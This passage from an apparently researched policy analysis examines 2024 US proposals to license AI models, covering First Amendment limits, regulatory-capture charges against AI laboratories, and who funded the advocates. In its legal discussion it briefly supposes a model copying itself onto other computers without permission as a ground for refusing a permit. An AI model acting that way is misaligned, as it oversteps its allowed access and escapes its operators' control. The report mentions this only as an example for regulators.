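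Comparing model weights to that precedent doesn't much help the case for Gladstone's proposed nonproliferation office. The judge had evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but Mark and Scher acknowledge that nobody has shown comparable destruction by AI. They also acknowledge that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for speculative risks, even existential ones.

They are more optimistic about permits, though their reasoning depends on what an agency tests. If the agency refuses a permit because a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a court would probably treat that as a rule about the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly fitted to it. If the agency refuses because the model copies itself onto other computers without permission, that is closer to conduct, and a court might apply intermediate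 scrutiny, which requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software under this easier standard.

Mark and Scher think even a content-based rule could survive. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was planning an imminent attack. They argue that an open model with dangerous abilities would also lend resources to violent people. But the charity meant to work directly with named groups, and the Court stressed that the law left independent speech alone. The analogy is weaker for a company that posts weights publicly, because it isn't coordinating with anyone.

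They also treat open release and access through a company's servers as if the same analysis covered both. Safety tests for a closed service can look like ordinary product regulation, but a developer who is refused permission to release a model's weights cannot publish them at all. The government could reply that the developer may still offer the model online. That would satisfy somebody who wants answers from the model, but not a researcher who wants to examine or change it.

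CDT's strongest objection was that many proposals rely on features that don't clearly indicate danger, such as the number of calculations used in training. In Junger the court required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would actually reduce them. That is a serious problem for a compute threshold, and also a problem for the part of the Center's bill that required permits for any model near the frontier. If the agency refused a permit for the imaginary Heron, which tests well and has no known dangerous ability, the agency's lawyers would have to defend the refusal by pointing to what nobody yet understood about such models. They would have a much better case against a model that had already helped testers design a pathogen.

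### Rules the rights groups would accept

CDT supported some regulation of AI companies and ranked the options by how many constitutional problems they would cause. It considered permits the worst, followed by compulsory disclosures and risk assessments, while rules for particular uses raised the fewest problems. When a landlord, lender or employer uses a model to make decisions about people, CDT thought the government had broad power to prevent discrimination by requiring audits and transparency, and even by restricting the training data. It also thought the government could prosecute companies that market models for illegal purposes or deceive customers about them.

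CDT's reasons were practical as well as legal. It argued that a model that seems fair in the laboratory can discriminate once a company builds it into a hiring system, and that a fair system can sometimes include a biased model, so regulators learn more by examining the system in use. CDT also doubted that large companies would police bias themselves, and noted that some had obstructed outside research into their products. It valued open models partly because a company can't easily stop people from studying them.

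In its July 2026 letters, industry asked for the freedom to publish and use open models, and mostly left out such duties. CDT's approach also has a gap, because audits and discrimination suits work against a bank or an employer that can be located and has a reputation to protect, but do nothing to deter somebody who downloads a model to make a weapon.

CDT was also wary of some disclosure rules. Requiring developers, particularly commercial ones, to publish facts about a model when they release it raises few problems. But a court might see a duty to report to the government before release as an informal prior restraint, because officials could use the time before release to press the developer not to publish. CDT thought the government might still justify such a duty if it needed early warning of a serious danger.

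The groups also disagree with one another. The Cato Institute, commenting in 2026 on a draft federal AI bill, wanted light federal rules that override state ones, and feared that outside audits would push developers into suppressing lawful speech. FIRE opposes California's chatbot law, partly because it presses companies to check users' ages, which FIRE sees as a threat to anonymity. The same objection would apply to the identity checks in the Center's bill, although FIRE doesn't seem to have commented on them. Neither group shares CDT's emphasis on discrimination.

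In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, so it blocked everyone. These were closed models, so nobody's right to publish weights was at stake, but Cato still objected, saying that AI tools are speech. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in The Eternally Radical Idea, a newsletter that carries FIRE's news, called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, mocked venture investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models and then cheered when Trump did it. His article is a polemic, but the contrast between these investors and the rights groups supports the view that the groups were defending a shared principle.

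### What no court has decided

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech. No appeals court has settled whether weights are speech, or whether a permit for releasing them could meet the Freedman standards. Neither 2024 proposal became law, so nobody had a reason to sue.

In 2026, Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open models. A Chinese company publishing from China probably can't claim First Amendment rights, but the Americans who download its models might. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American developer could argue that a ban on downloading Alibaba's Qwen models goes further than that rule did. The government would answer that a working model is more than a pamphlet, and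 courts would again have to decide whether weights are speech.

Officials have begun to control access to models without any new licensing law. In 2024, CDT asked for public comment on any export controls on AI models, but the government did not publish its June 2026 order. Later that month, SAN reported, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. Courts have nothing to review when a company accepts such an arrangement voluntarily. One business that lost access to Anthropic's models sued over the June order, but a judge could decide the case on whether export law allows such an order, without ruling on the First Amendment.

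## Were the proposals an attempt at regulatory capture?

Opponents of AI licensing have argued since 2023 that it would protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and some have called that its purpose. More than four months before Gladstone published its plan, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. The charge could mean three things about the two 2024 proposals, any of which could be true without the others: that large laboratories wrote or backed them, that the laboratories would have gained from them, or that their advocates were working for the laboratories.

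### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek out their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, whereas many people had assumed its purpose was to protect the public. Besides subsidies, he thought, firms want the state to keep out new rivals and hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to hold back margarine. A permit requirement for AI models could do both, because start-ups would need permission to enter the market and the rule could restrict free downloadable models, which can substitute for paid chatbots.

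Regulatory capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, describes how it can happen innocently when lawmakers who know little about a technology ask for advice from those who understand it, and in AI those are often the dominant companies. The paper adds that AI is unusually prone to capture because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated.

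The same paper cites a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This is too broad to be useful here, since it would also cover Meta's campaign against licensing. Critics of the 2024 proposals allege that the firms to be regulated were steering the rules for their own benefit.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how sincere campaigners fit into this. Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers profited without having to coordinate with them. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the story to AI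 in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and AI chief executives who want protection from start-ups and open source as the bootleggers.

If Yandle was right, the advocates' sincerity does not rule out regulatory capture. But the fact that a company profits from a rule doesn't prove that it arranged the rule or that the rule is bad.

### Did the laboratories write or back the proposals?

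Gladstone had plenty of contact with the laboratories. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that conversations with "friends at the frontier labs, including OpenAI itself" had helped shape the company's views. According to TIME, he and his brother had earlier run an AI company that went through Y Combinator while Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, headed the accelerator. In June 2024 Gladstone AI (2024) advertised itself as the first company to deliver an application powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 to the US Air Force.

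The plan's sources also show Gladstone's closeness to the leading laboratories. Harris and colleagues list fourteen works at the end of their executive summary, and eleven are documents from OpenAI or Anthropic, statements by people at the leading laboratories, or news stories about those laboratories. Two others are Gladstone's own earlier work. Critics could reasonably say that Gladstone learned to fear AI from the people who build it, who benefit when officials believe their products are extremely powerful.

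But Gladstone used this material against the laboratories. Harris and colleagues cite executives' warnings as admissions, then argue that competition pushes the same executives to put new capabilities ahead of safety and security. TIME reported that many of the laboratories' safety staff seemed worried about the incentives behind their bosses' decisions. The full plan also rebuts the argument that companies can regulate themselves, and *On the Gladstone Report* discusses that rebuttal approvingly. The State Department funded the study, and a laboratory that had drafted the plan would be unlikely to have included any of this.

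Even less evidence connects the laboratories with the Center for AI Policy's bill. The Center praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories, but this is only an indirect link between the Center and the laboratories. No leading laboratory appears to have publicly endorsed either proposal.

The laboratories did help make licensing respectable, though. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. A few days later he and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold, without licences or audits. They were worried about systems far stronger than any that existed, whereas Gladstone's example figures would have covered GPT-4. The 2024 proposals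 applied an idea OpenAI had helped popularise, but much sooner and more harshly than OpenAI had suggested.

When governments came closer to passing rules, OpenAI tended to ask for less regulation. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret their rules on high-risk AI narrowly as an example of capture. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which required safety plans but no permits. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

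For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as one of industry's methods. Altman's testimony fits that description, since he helped decide which remedy senators would discuss. But by these experts' account, a captured law would usually be weak, and nobody thought the Center's bill was weak.

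The public evidence doesn't support the claim that laboratories wrote or backed the two proposals. It supports only the looser claim that the laboratories' warnings and OpenAI's early support for licensing made such proposals easier to write.

### Would the laboratories have gained?

The Center's bill is the critics' best evidence. Under section 8(f), the agency would have scored applicants partly on their "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out their safety plans. It would also have considered their "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and their plans for insurance and for detecting incidents. Mowshowitz took this to mean that following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit, and that officials could refuse one because they felt uneasy about the applicant or because it had annoyed them. He thought the clause could lead to officials denying Elon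 Musk a permit, or shutting out newcomers generally.

Suppose two companies submit identical models with identical safety plans. One has released a dozen models and published a forecast of each one's capabilities. The other is a year old and has released nothing. The older company would probably score higher, although its model is no safer. A decent argument for this is that a company that has kept its promises is more likely to keep them again. Mowshowitz also argued that a system without room for judgement would have to be much stricter with everybody, since companies would look for ways around fixed rules. But he was uncomfortable with how much trust the bill placed in officials, and he named favouritism towards insiders and regulatory capture as dangers of its approach.

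Applying for permits would also have cost small developers proportionally more. If the lawyers, audits and tests for one model cost $5 million, they would add 1% to a laboratory's $500 million training budget but 25% to a start-up's $20 million budget. The bill tried to soften this with "support for small business" and with the fee exemptions that Green-Lowe had cited against Chilson in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. But fees would probably have been the smallest part of the cost, and Mowshowitz thought any fee big enough to matter would be outrageous.

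The permit criteria would also have kept some open models from publication. NTIA lists as one benefit of open models that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". A law that held back the most capable ones would have left more of that control with those developers.

The table compares what a leading laboratory that publishes no weights might have gained and lost from the main provisions.

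| Provision | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Center's bill: scoring on resources and reputation | Scores better than newcomers | Officials can turn against it |
| Center's bill: criteria on tracing and recalling models | Open rivals at the frontier struggle to qualify | It has to meet the criteria too |
| Center's bill: exemption for existing systems | Keeps selling its current models | Needs permits for their successors |
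| Center's bill: strict liability | Can insure itself more easily than a start-up can | Pays for harm that it could not foresee |
| Gladstone: cap on training | Nobody can build a much stronger model | Neither can the laboratory |
| Gladstone: possible ban on publishing powerful weights | Free substitutes disappear | Almost none |

The cap on training is the best evidence against the charge. TIME gave the example of a limit just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Gemini, which would have kept OpenAI and Google from moving far ahead while letting slower companies catch up. TIME noted that some companies were planning to use 10 or 100 times more computing power for their next models. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* estimated that Meta had enough chips to put about 10^27 FLOP into a single model within a year, a hundred times the level at which Gladstone's example figures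 would have banned training.

Those figures would have put GPT-4 over the limit, which would have created the monopoly that worried Mowshowitz. Even that advantage would have shrunk as programmers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power. The agency Gladstone proposed could also have raised the limit once there was enough evidence that stronger systems were safe. It is hard to see why OpenAI, which was raising money on the promise of much better models, would have wanted any version of such a limit.

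Nvidia, which sells the chips, may have had the most to lose from a cap. The same commenter expected it to earn well over $100 billion a year from its next generation of chips, and pointed out that this gave it a motive to lobby against compute limits and the money to do so.

### Would the bill have kept the laboratories out of the agency?

Firms can also capture an agency after a law has passed, by supplying its staff and hiring them afterwards. Section 4(b) of the Center's bill addressed this danger with rules for the agency's senior officials. They could not own AI-related stocks or have other conflicts of interest, could not have worked at a frontier laboratory within the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between the agency and the industry, but wondered whether these rules were too harsh.

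The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would certainly have made hiring difficult, because few people understand the newest models and many of them have recently worked for the companies that make them. The bill would have helped by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay well above normal government rates for many posts. But without recent insiders, the agency might have depended more on what companies chose to tell it, which is the route to capture that *Law Proofing the Future* describes. The panels judging applications would also have relied on private technical evaluators. Section 4(b), as Mowshowitz summarised it, covered senior staff, so the independence of those evaluators would have depended on other rules.

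Jules Robins, who also read the whole bill, liked another safeguard, which gave a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not being cautious enough. That would have helped against an administrator who was too friendly to OpenAI, but a newcomer with a harmless model facing an overcautious administrator would still have had to rely on an appeal.

The reputation clause might not have favoured the same companies for long, either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in 2026 as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It also points to the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic over a contract for classified work, at about the time OpenAI signed one. Officials with broad discretion over AI can evidently favour one leading laboratory over another, and their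 choice may change with the next election.

Other industries would also try to influence such an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. Hospitals or law firms might press an AI regulator to keep useful products off the market, which would hurt OpenAI as much as any start-up. The same paper argues that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, preferring to exploit existing rules.

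The Center's bill would probably have strengthened the leading closed laboratories against open and new rivals near the frontier, but it would also have raised the laboratories' own costs and legal risks. Whether they would have gained overall depends mostly on the liability rules and on how readily the agency granted permits. Gladstone's possible ban on publishing weights would have helped them too, but Gladstone's proposed cap on training would have hurt them far more.

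### Were the advocates working for the laboratories?

No public evidence shows that Gladstone or the Center took money or instructions from AI companies, or coordinated with them, in proposing these measures. Gladstone's use of GPT-4 is a commercial tie to OpenAI, but a customer had little reason to propose banning OpenAI's next product. The Center proposed barring the laboratories' recent employees from running the agency and making the laboratories strictly liable for what their models did, and a group serving the laboratories would not have proposed either measure.

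Gladstone did have its own commercial interest. It earned money by briefing government officials on AI, and TIME noted that parts of the plan recommended heavy government spending on teaching officials how AI works. Three months after publishing the plan, Gladstone announced a "Safety Forward" briefing series, beginning with a guide for Congress that urged lawmakers to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protections. Such an interest is ordinary for a consulting firm and doesn't mean that the brothers exaggerated their fears, but it is better documented than the claim that Gladstone was serving OpenAI.

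The brothers also presented themselves as friends of the industry. Jeremie Harris told TIME that they had grown up with the philosophy of moving fast and breaking things, and that one of the worst outcomes would be a catastrophe that shut down AI research for everybody. A suspicious reader could take that as loyalty to the industry, but someone who liked the technology and was frightened of it could say the same thing.

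Chilson, the Center's harshest critic, tied the bill and its backers to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar and part of which prioritizes catastrophic risk. He did not rest his case on the Center serving the laboratories. Philanthropic grants may have shaped what the Center wanted, but a claim that donors' convictions influenced it needs different evidence from a claim that corporate profit did.

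In Yandle's terms, Gladstone and the Center look like Baptists. The bootleggers are harder to find in 2024, because by then the companies that stood to benefit from licensing were mostly resisting much milder rules.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for since

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the AI labs' later lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

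Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer about start-ups, but it does not cover large rivals that give their models away, such as Meta or Alibaba, whose models could take the most business from Anthropic.

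Open models became the main issue in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies, which compete fiercely for customers, were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that Sacks and other critics thought this could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei argued that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, as Edouard Harris, who had no model to sell, had argued in 2024.

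OpenAI's position is less clear. It has published an open model, and a spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness". The company described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, and did not explain how that would work. It later signed the industry letter in defence of open weights.

Both companies have also complained about distillation. In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack against it. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on independently built models. Their worry is reasonable, because a company accused of distillation may find it hard to prove where its model's abilities came from.

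Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, and then said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. He argued that such models could become basic infrastructure for new software, as Linux did for the internet, and that American restrictions would leave that role to foreign models. He thought the complaint about distillation was hypocritical, since the leading laboratories had trained their own models on whatever they could find, and Anthropic had paid a large settlement to authors over a library of pirated books.

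Masnick's article is openly hostile, and whether his headline is fair depends on what Anthropic would require before release. If developers had to be able to revoke access to a model, no open model could comply, and a promise not to ban open models would mean little. The Center's bill had the same problem. If developers only had to show by testing that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities, an open model without those abilities could pass. The proposals that Mishcon de Reya examined are closer to this second approach, since they rely on capability tests and exempt smaller developers.

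Even honestly run tests would favour Anthropic. The open models most likely to fail would be the strongest ones, which compete most directly with its own, and Anthropic could keep selling a model with the same dangerous abilities from its servers, behind filters. That may be the right policy if the danger is real. Fear and profit would both lead Anthropic to this proposal, so nobody can tell from its position alone which one motivates it.

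Anthropic's support for rules that bind itself is some evidence that it acted out of fear. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Testing twice a year would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, but lawsuits and bad public reports could be costly.

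The laboratories now also write complete proposals, which nobody has shown that they did in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI, 2026). In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single laboratory, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. OpenAI supplied this full proposal, for rules that would govern the company itself, while Washington was looking for a federal approach. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

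That is much closer to what Stigler described than anything Gladstone or the Center did. It is not yet capture, because Congress can reject or rewrite the blueprints, and companies have a legitimate place in debates about their own regulation. Mishcon de Reya advised, in response to Anthropic's proposals, that laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Following that advice would remove much of the danger. If an independent body decided which abilities were too dangerous to publish, Anthropic might still profit from the decision but would not make it.

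## Who funded the advocates, and does it matter?

Chilson tied the Center for AI Policy's bill to effective altruism. By then, reporters had traced tens of millions of dollars from the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, into Washington. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, directs the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It doesn't appear to have paid for either of the 2024 proposals. The State Department paid for Gladstone's plan, and Open Philanthropy rejected the Center's request for money.

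Critics of this funding have complained that the public couldn't see who was paying, that the money changed what people argued, and that the arguments were wrong. These complaints are easy to confuse, and the evidence is strongest for the first.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

The best-known account is Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, five months before Gladstone's plan. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, specialists who work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022.

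The placements were close to the centre of AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for his AI plans, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing plan with Senator Hawley, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. His office would not tell Bordelon whether the fellow was helping with the plan.

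The table sets the main grants that Bordelon listed beside what the two 2024 groups received.

| Recipient | What it does | Money from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute | Places fellows in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Studies technology and security | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
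| RAND | Research organisation that advises government | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Campaigns on catastrophic risk, later sponsored SB 1047 | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| OpenAI | Develops AI models | $30 million in 2017, when it was a nonprofit |
| Gladstone AI | Wrote the action plan | None known |
| Center for AI Policy | Wrote the RAAIA | Application refused |

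In the same month, Matsakis (2023), in the Semafor article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's total spending on the dangers of future AI models at more than $330 million. That figure covers technical research as well as policy, so it is not a lobbying budget. Matsakis also found advocates with other backers. Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

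Bordelon also described personal and financial ties between Open Philanthropy and the laboratories. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help the biggest AI companies keep their lead by pushing for licensing.

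Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and so help smaller rivals. That depends on how a rule is written, as the Center's scoring clause showed. The ties also didn't reliably predict someone's position on licensing. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

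### Who paid Gladstone and the Center?

The State Department's $250,000 in funding for Gladstone is public record, and there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy added to it. Bordelon listed the State Department among the agencies where Horizon fellows worked, but nothing connects those fellows with the Gladstone contract.

Mark Beall, the plan's third author and a former Defense Department official, left his job as Gladstone's chief executive to found a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. TIME reported that the committee launched on the day Gladstone published the plan. It wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024 and hoped to raise millions of dollars, but it did not disclose what donors had promised. Congress passed no such law. The launch made the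 study easier to dismiss as campaign material, though it isn't evidence that politics shaped the study.

Most of what is known about the Center's finances comes from posts that Jason Green-Lowe wrote in 2025, first to appeal for money and then to criticise the funders who had refused it. Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center in June 2023. Fundraising was easy in 2024. Several donors, whom Green-Lowe did not name in this account, wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on a video call. He reckoned that he spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising that person's salary for a year. By January 2025 the Center had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year.

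The Center's income then fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the funders that had turned him down. These are most of the institutions that fund work on catastrophic AI risk. In May 2025 the Center had about $150,000 left, enough for one more month.

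In a refusal letter that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. It added that it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a form letter in March 2024, before the Center formally announced its bill. One of the fund's managers later told Green-Lowe that the Center seemed to blur the danger of unreliable AI with the danger of extinction, which Green-Lowe denied. A reviewer for another funder admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

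Green-Lowe also asked individuals for help. One supporter gave $10,000. Another reader warned that when every major funder has passed on a group, there is usually a reason that none of them wants to make public. In June 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that he could no longer pay anyone and that the Center had stopped operating. He kept the corporation and its website in case more money came in. He estimated that the movement had spent about $2 million on the Center.

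His own explanation was that funders preferred researchers to lobbyists. He counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and found that almost nobody on the funders' staffs had worked in politics or for a conventional foundation. He had just lost his organisation, so he was hardly neutral, but his account fits the grants in the table, which went mostly to think tanks and fellowships. It also fits Muehlhauser's stated view that most progress on extreme AI risks comes from people who work behind the scenes for years.

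Chilson was right in one respect to connect the Center with effective altruism, since Green-Lowe said he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. But Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, did not keep the Center going, and the Center closed for lack of an amount that was small compared with Open Philanthropy's other grants. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year for AI governance alone.

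### What industry spent

In late 2023 Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist and former effective altruist, called the money behind AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". He told Politico for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that people in technology who disagreed had no funding or organisations to answer with.

In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from America. Politico reported that some lawmakers had already softened their warnings about AI. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

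*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 1,552 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. It counts a lobbyist once for each client, so the 2023 figure represents 2,136 people. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports 1,672 in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. The two series don't quite match, probably because Public Citizen's later study, *Generative Influence*, also counts lobbying on data centres. In 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

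Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Much of this went to issues other than model weights, such as electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have asked for some regulation, were spending more than ever on lobbying by early 2026.

Even so, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024 across all subjects, according to Green-Lowe, which is fifteen times the Center's minimum yearly budget. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance looks closer to the industry's lobbying total, if Green-Lowe's estimate is right. But most of that money paid for research and training, and think tank researchers generally can't ask a senator for a vote as industry lobbyists can.

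Larger sums went into elections. Sludge reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", advertised a war chest of $125 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (October 2026) traced $25 million to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, and a combined $50 million to Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm. The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

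These donors had different interests in open models, but they all supported a super PAC that wanted light federal rules. OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The couple later backed out of a pledge for another $25 million, according to the New York Times.

Funding for advocates of safety rules grew too. A group called Guardrails Alliance formed to oppose Leading the Future, and Anthropic financed its own political committees. So by 2026 the advocates of regulation had a corporate backer with a commercial interest in the outcome. Nobody has shown that Gladstone or the Center had such a backer in 2024.

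### Could the public see who was paying?

Horizon's website listed where its fellows worked, so their presence in Congress was not secret. But someone who dealt with a Senate office would not have known that Moskovitz's money had paid for the fellow they were meeting. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign-policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

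Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had promised to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity.

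Bordelon's clearest example of secrecy was a detailed licensing plan that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed in April 2023. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final. That may be true, but the staffers had already seen it, while people who would have objected could not read it. Gladstone published at least a summary of its plan and the Center published its bill, and both groups faced the criticism that followed.

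In December 2023, members of both parties on a House of Representatives committee raised a similar concern about public money. They wrote to ask how the government's new AI Safety Institute planned to choose which outside groups to fund, since they could find no announcement or competition, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Alarmed Over Lack of AI Grant Transparency* (2023). The letter did not name RAND as a possible recipient, but Politico did. The institute's parent agency answered that it had decided nothing yet.

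Gladstone's funding was the easiest to trace among the advocates. The Center was open about what it wanted from Congress, but as a 501(c)(4) it did not have to publish its donors. Super PACs have to report theirs to the Federal Election Commission, which is how Reuters could give exact figures for Leading the Future. A super PAC's donors may also support nonprofits that the law doesn't require to report their donors.

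In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit control, the company used subpoenas to look for hidden donors behind several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI-policy group Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said that Musk had nothing to do with Encode.

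A company can reasonably ask who is paying its critics, but OpenAI didn't need messages about a state bill to do that, and few small nonprofits can afford to fight a subpoena. Funding chains can also mislead. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* lists the Future of Life Institute among Encode's supporters, and a foundation financed by Musk had paid for part of that institute's work. An investigator could connect Musk to Encode this way without learning whether he had ever influenced Encode.

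### Did the money change what people argued?

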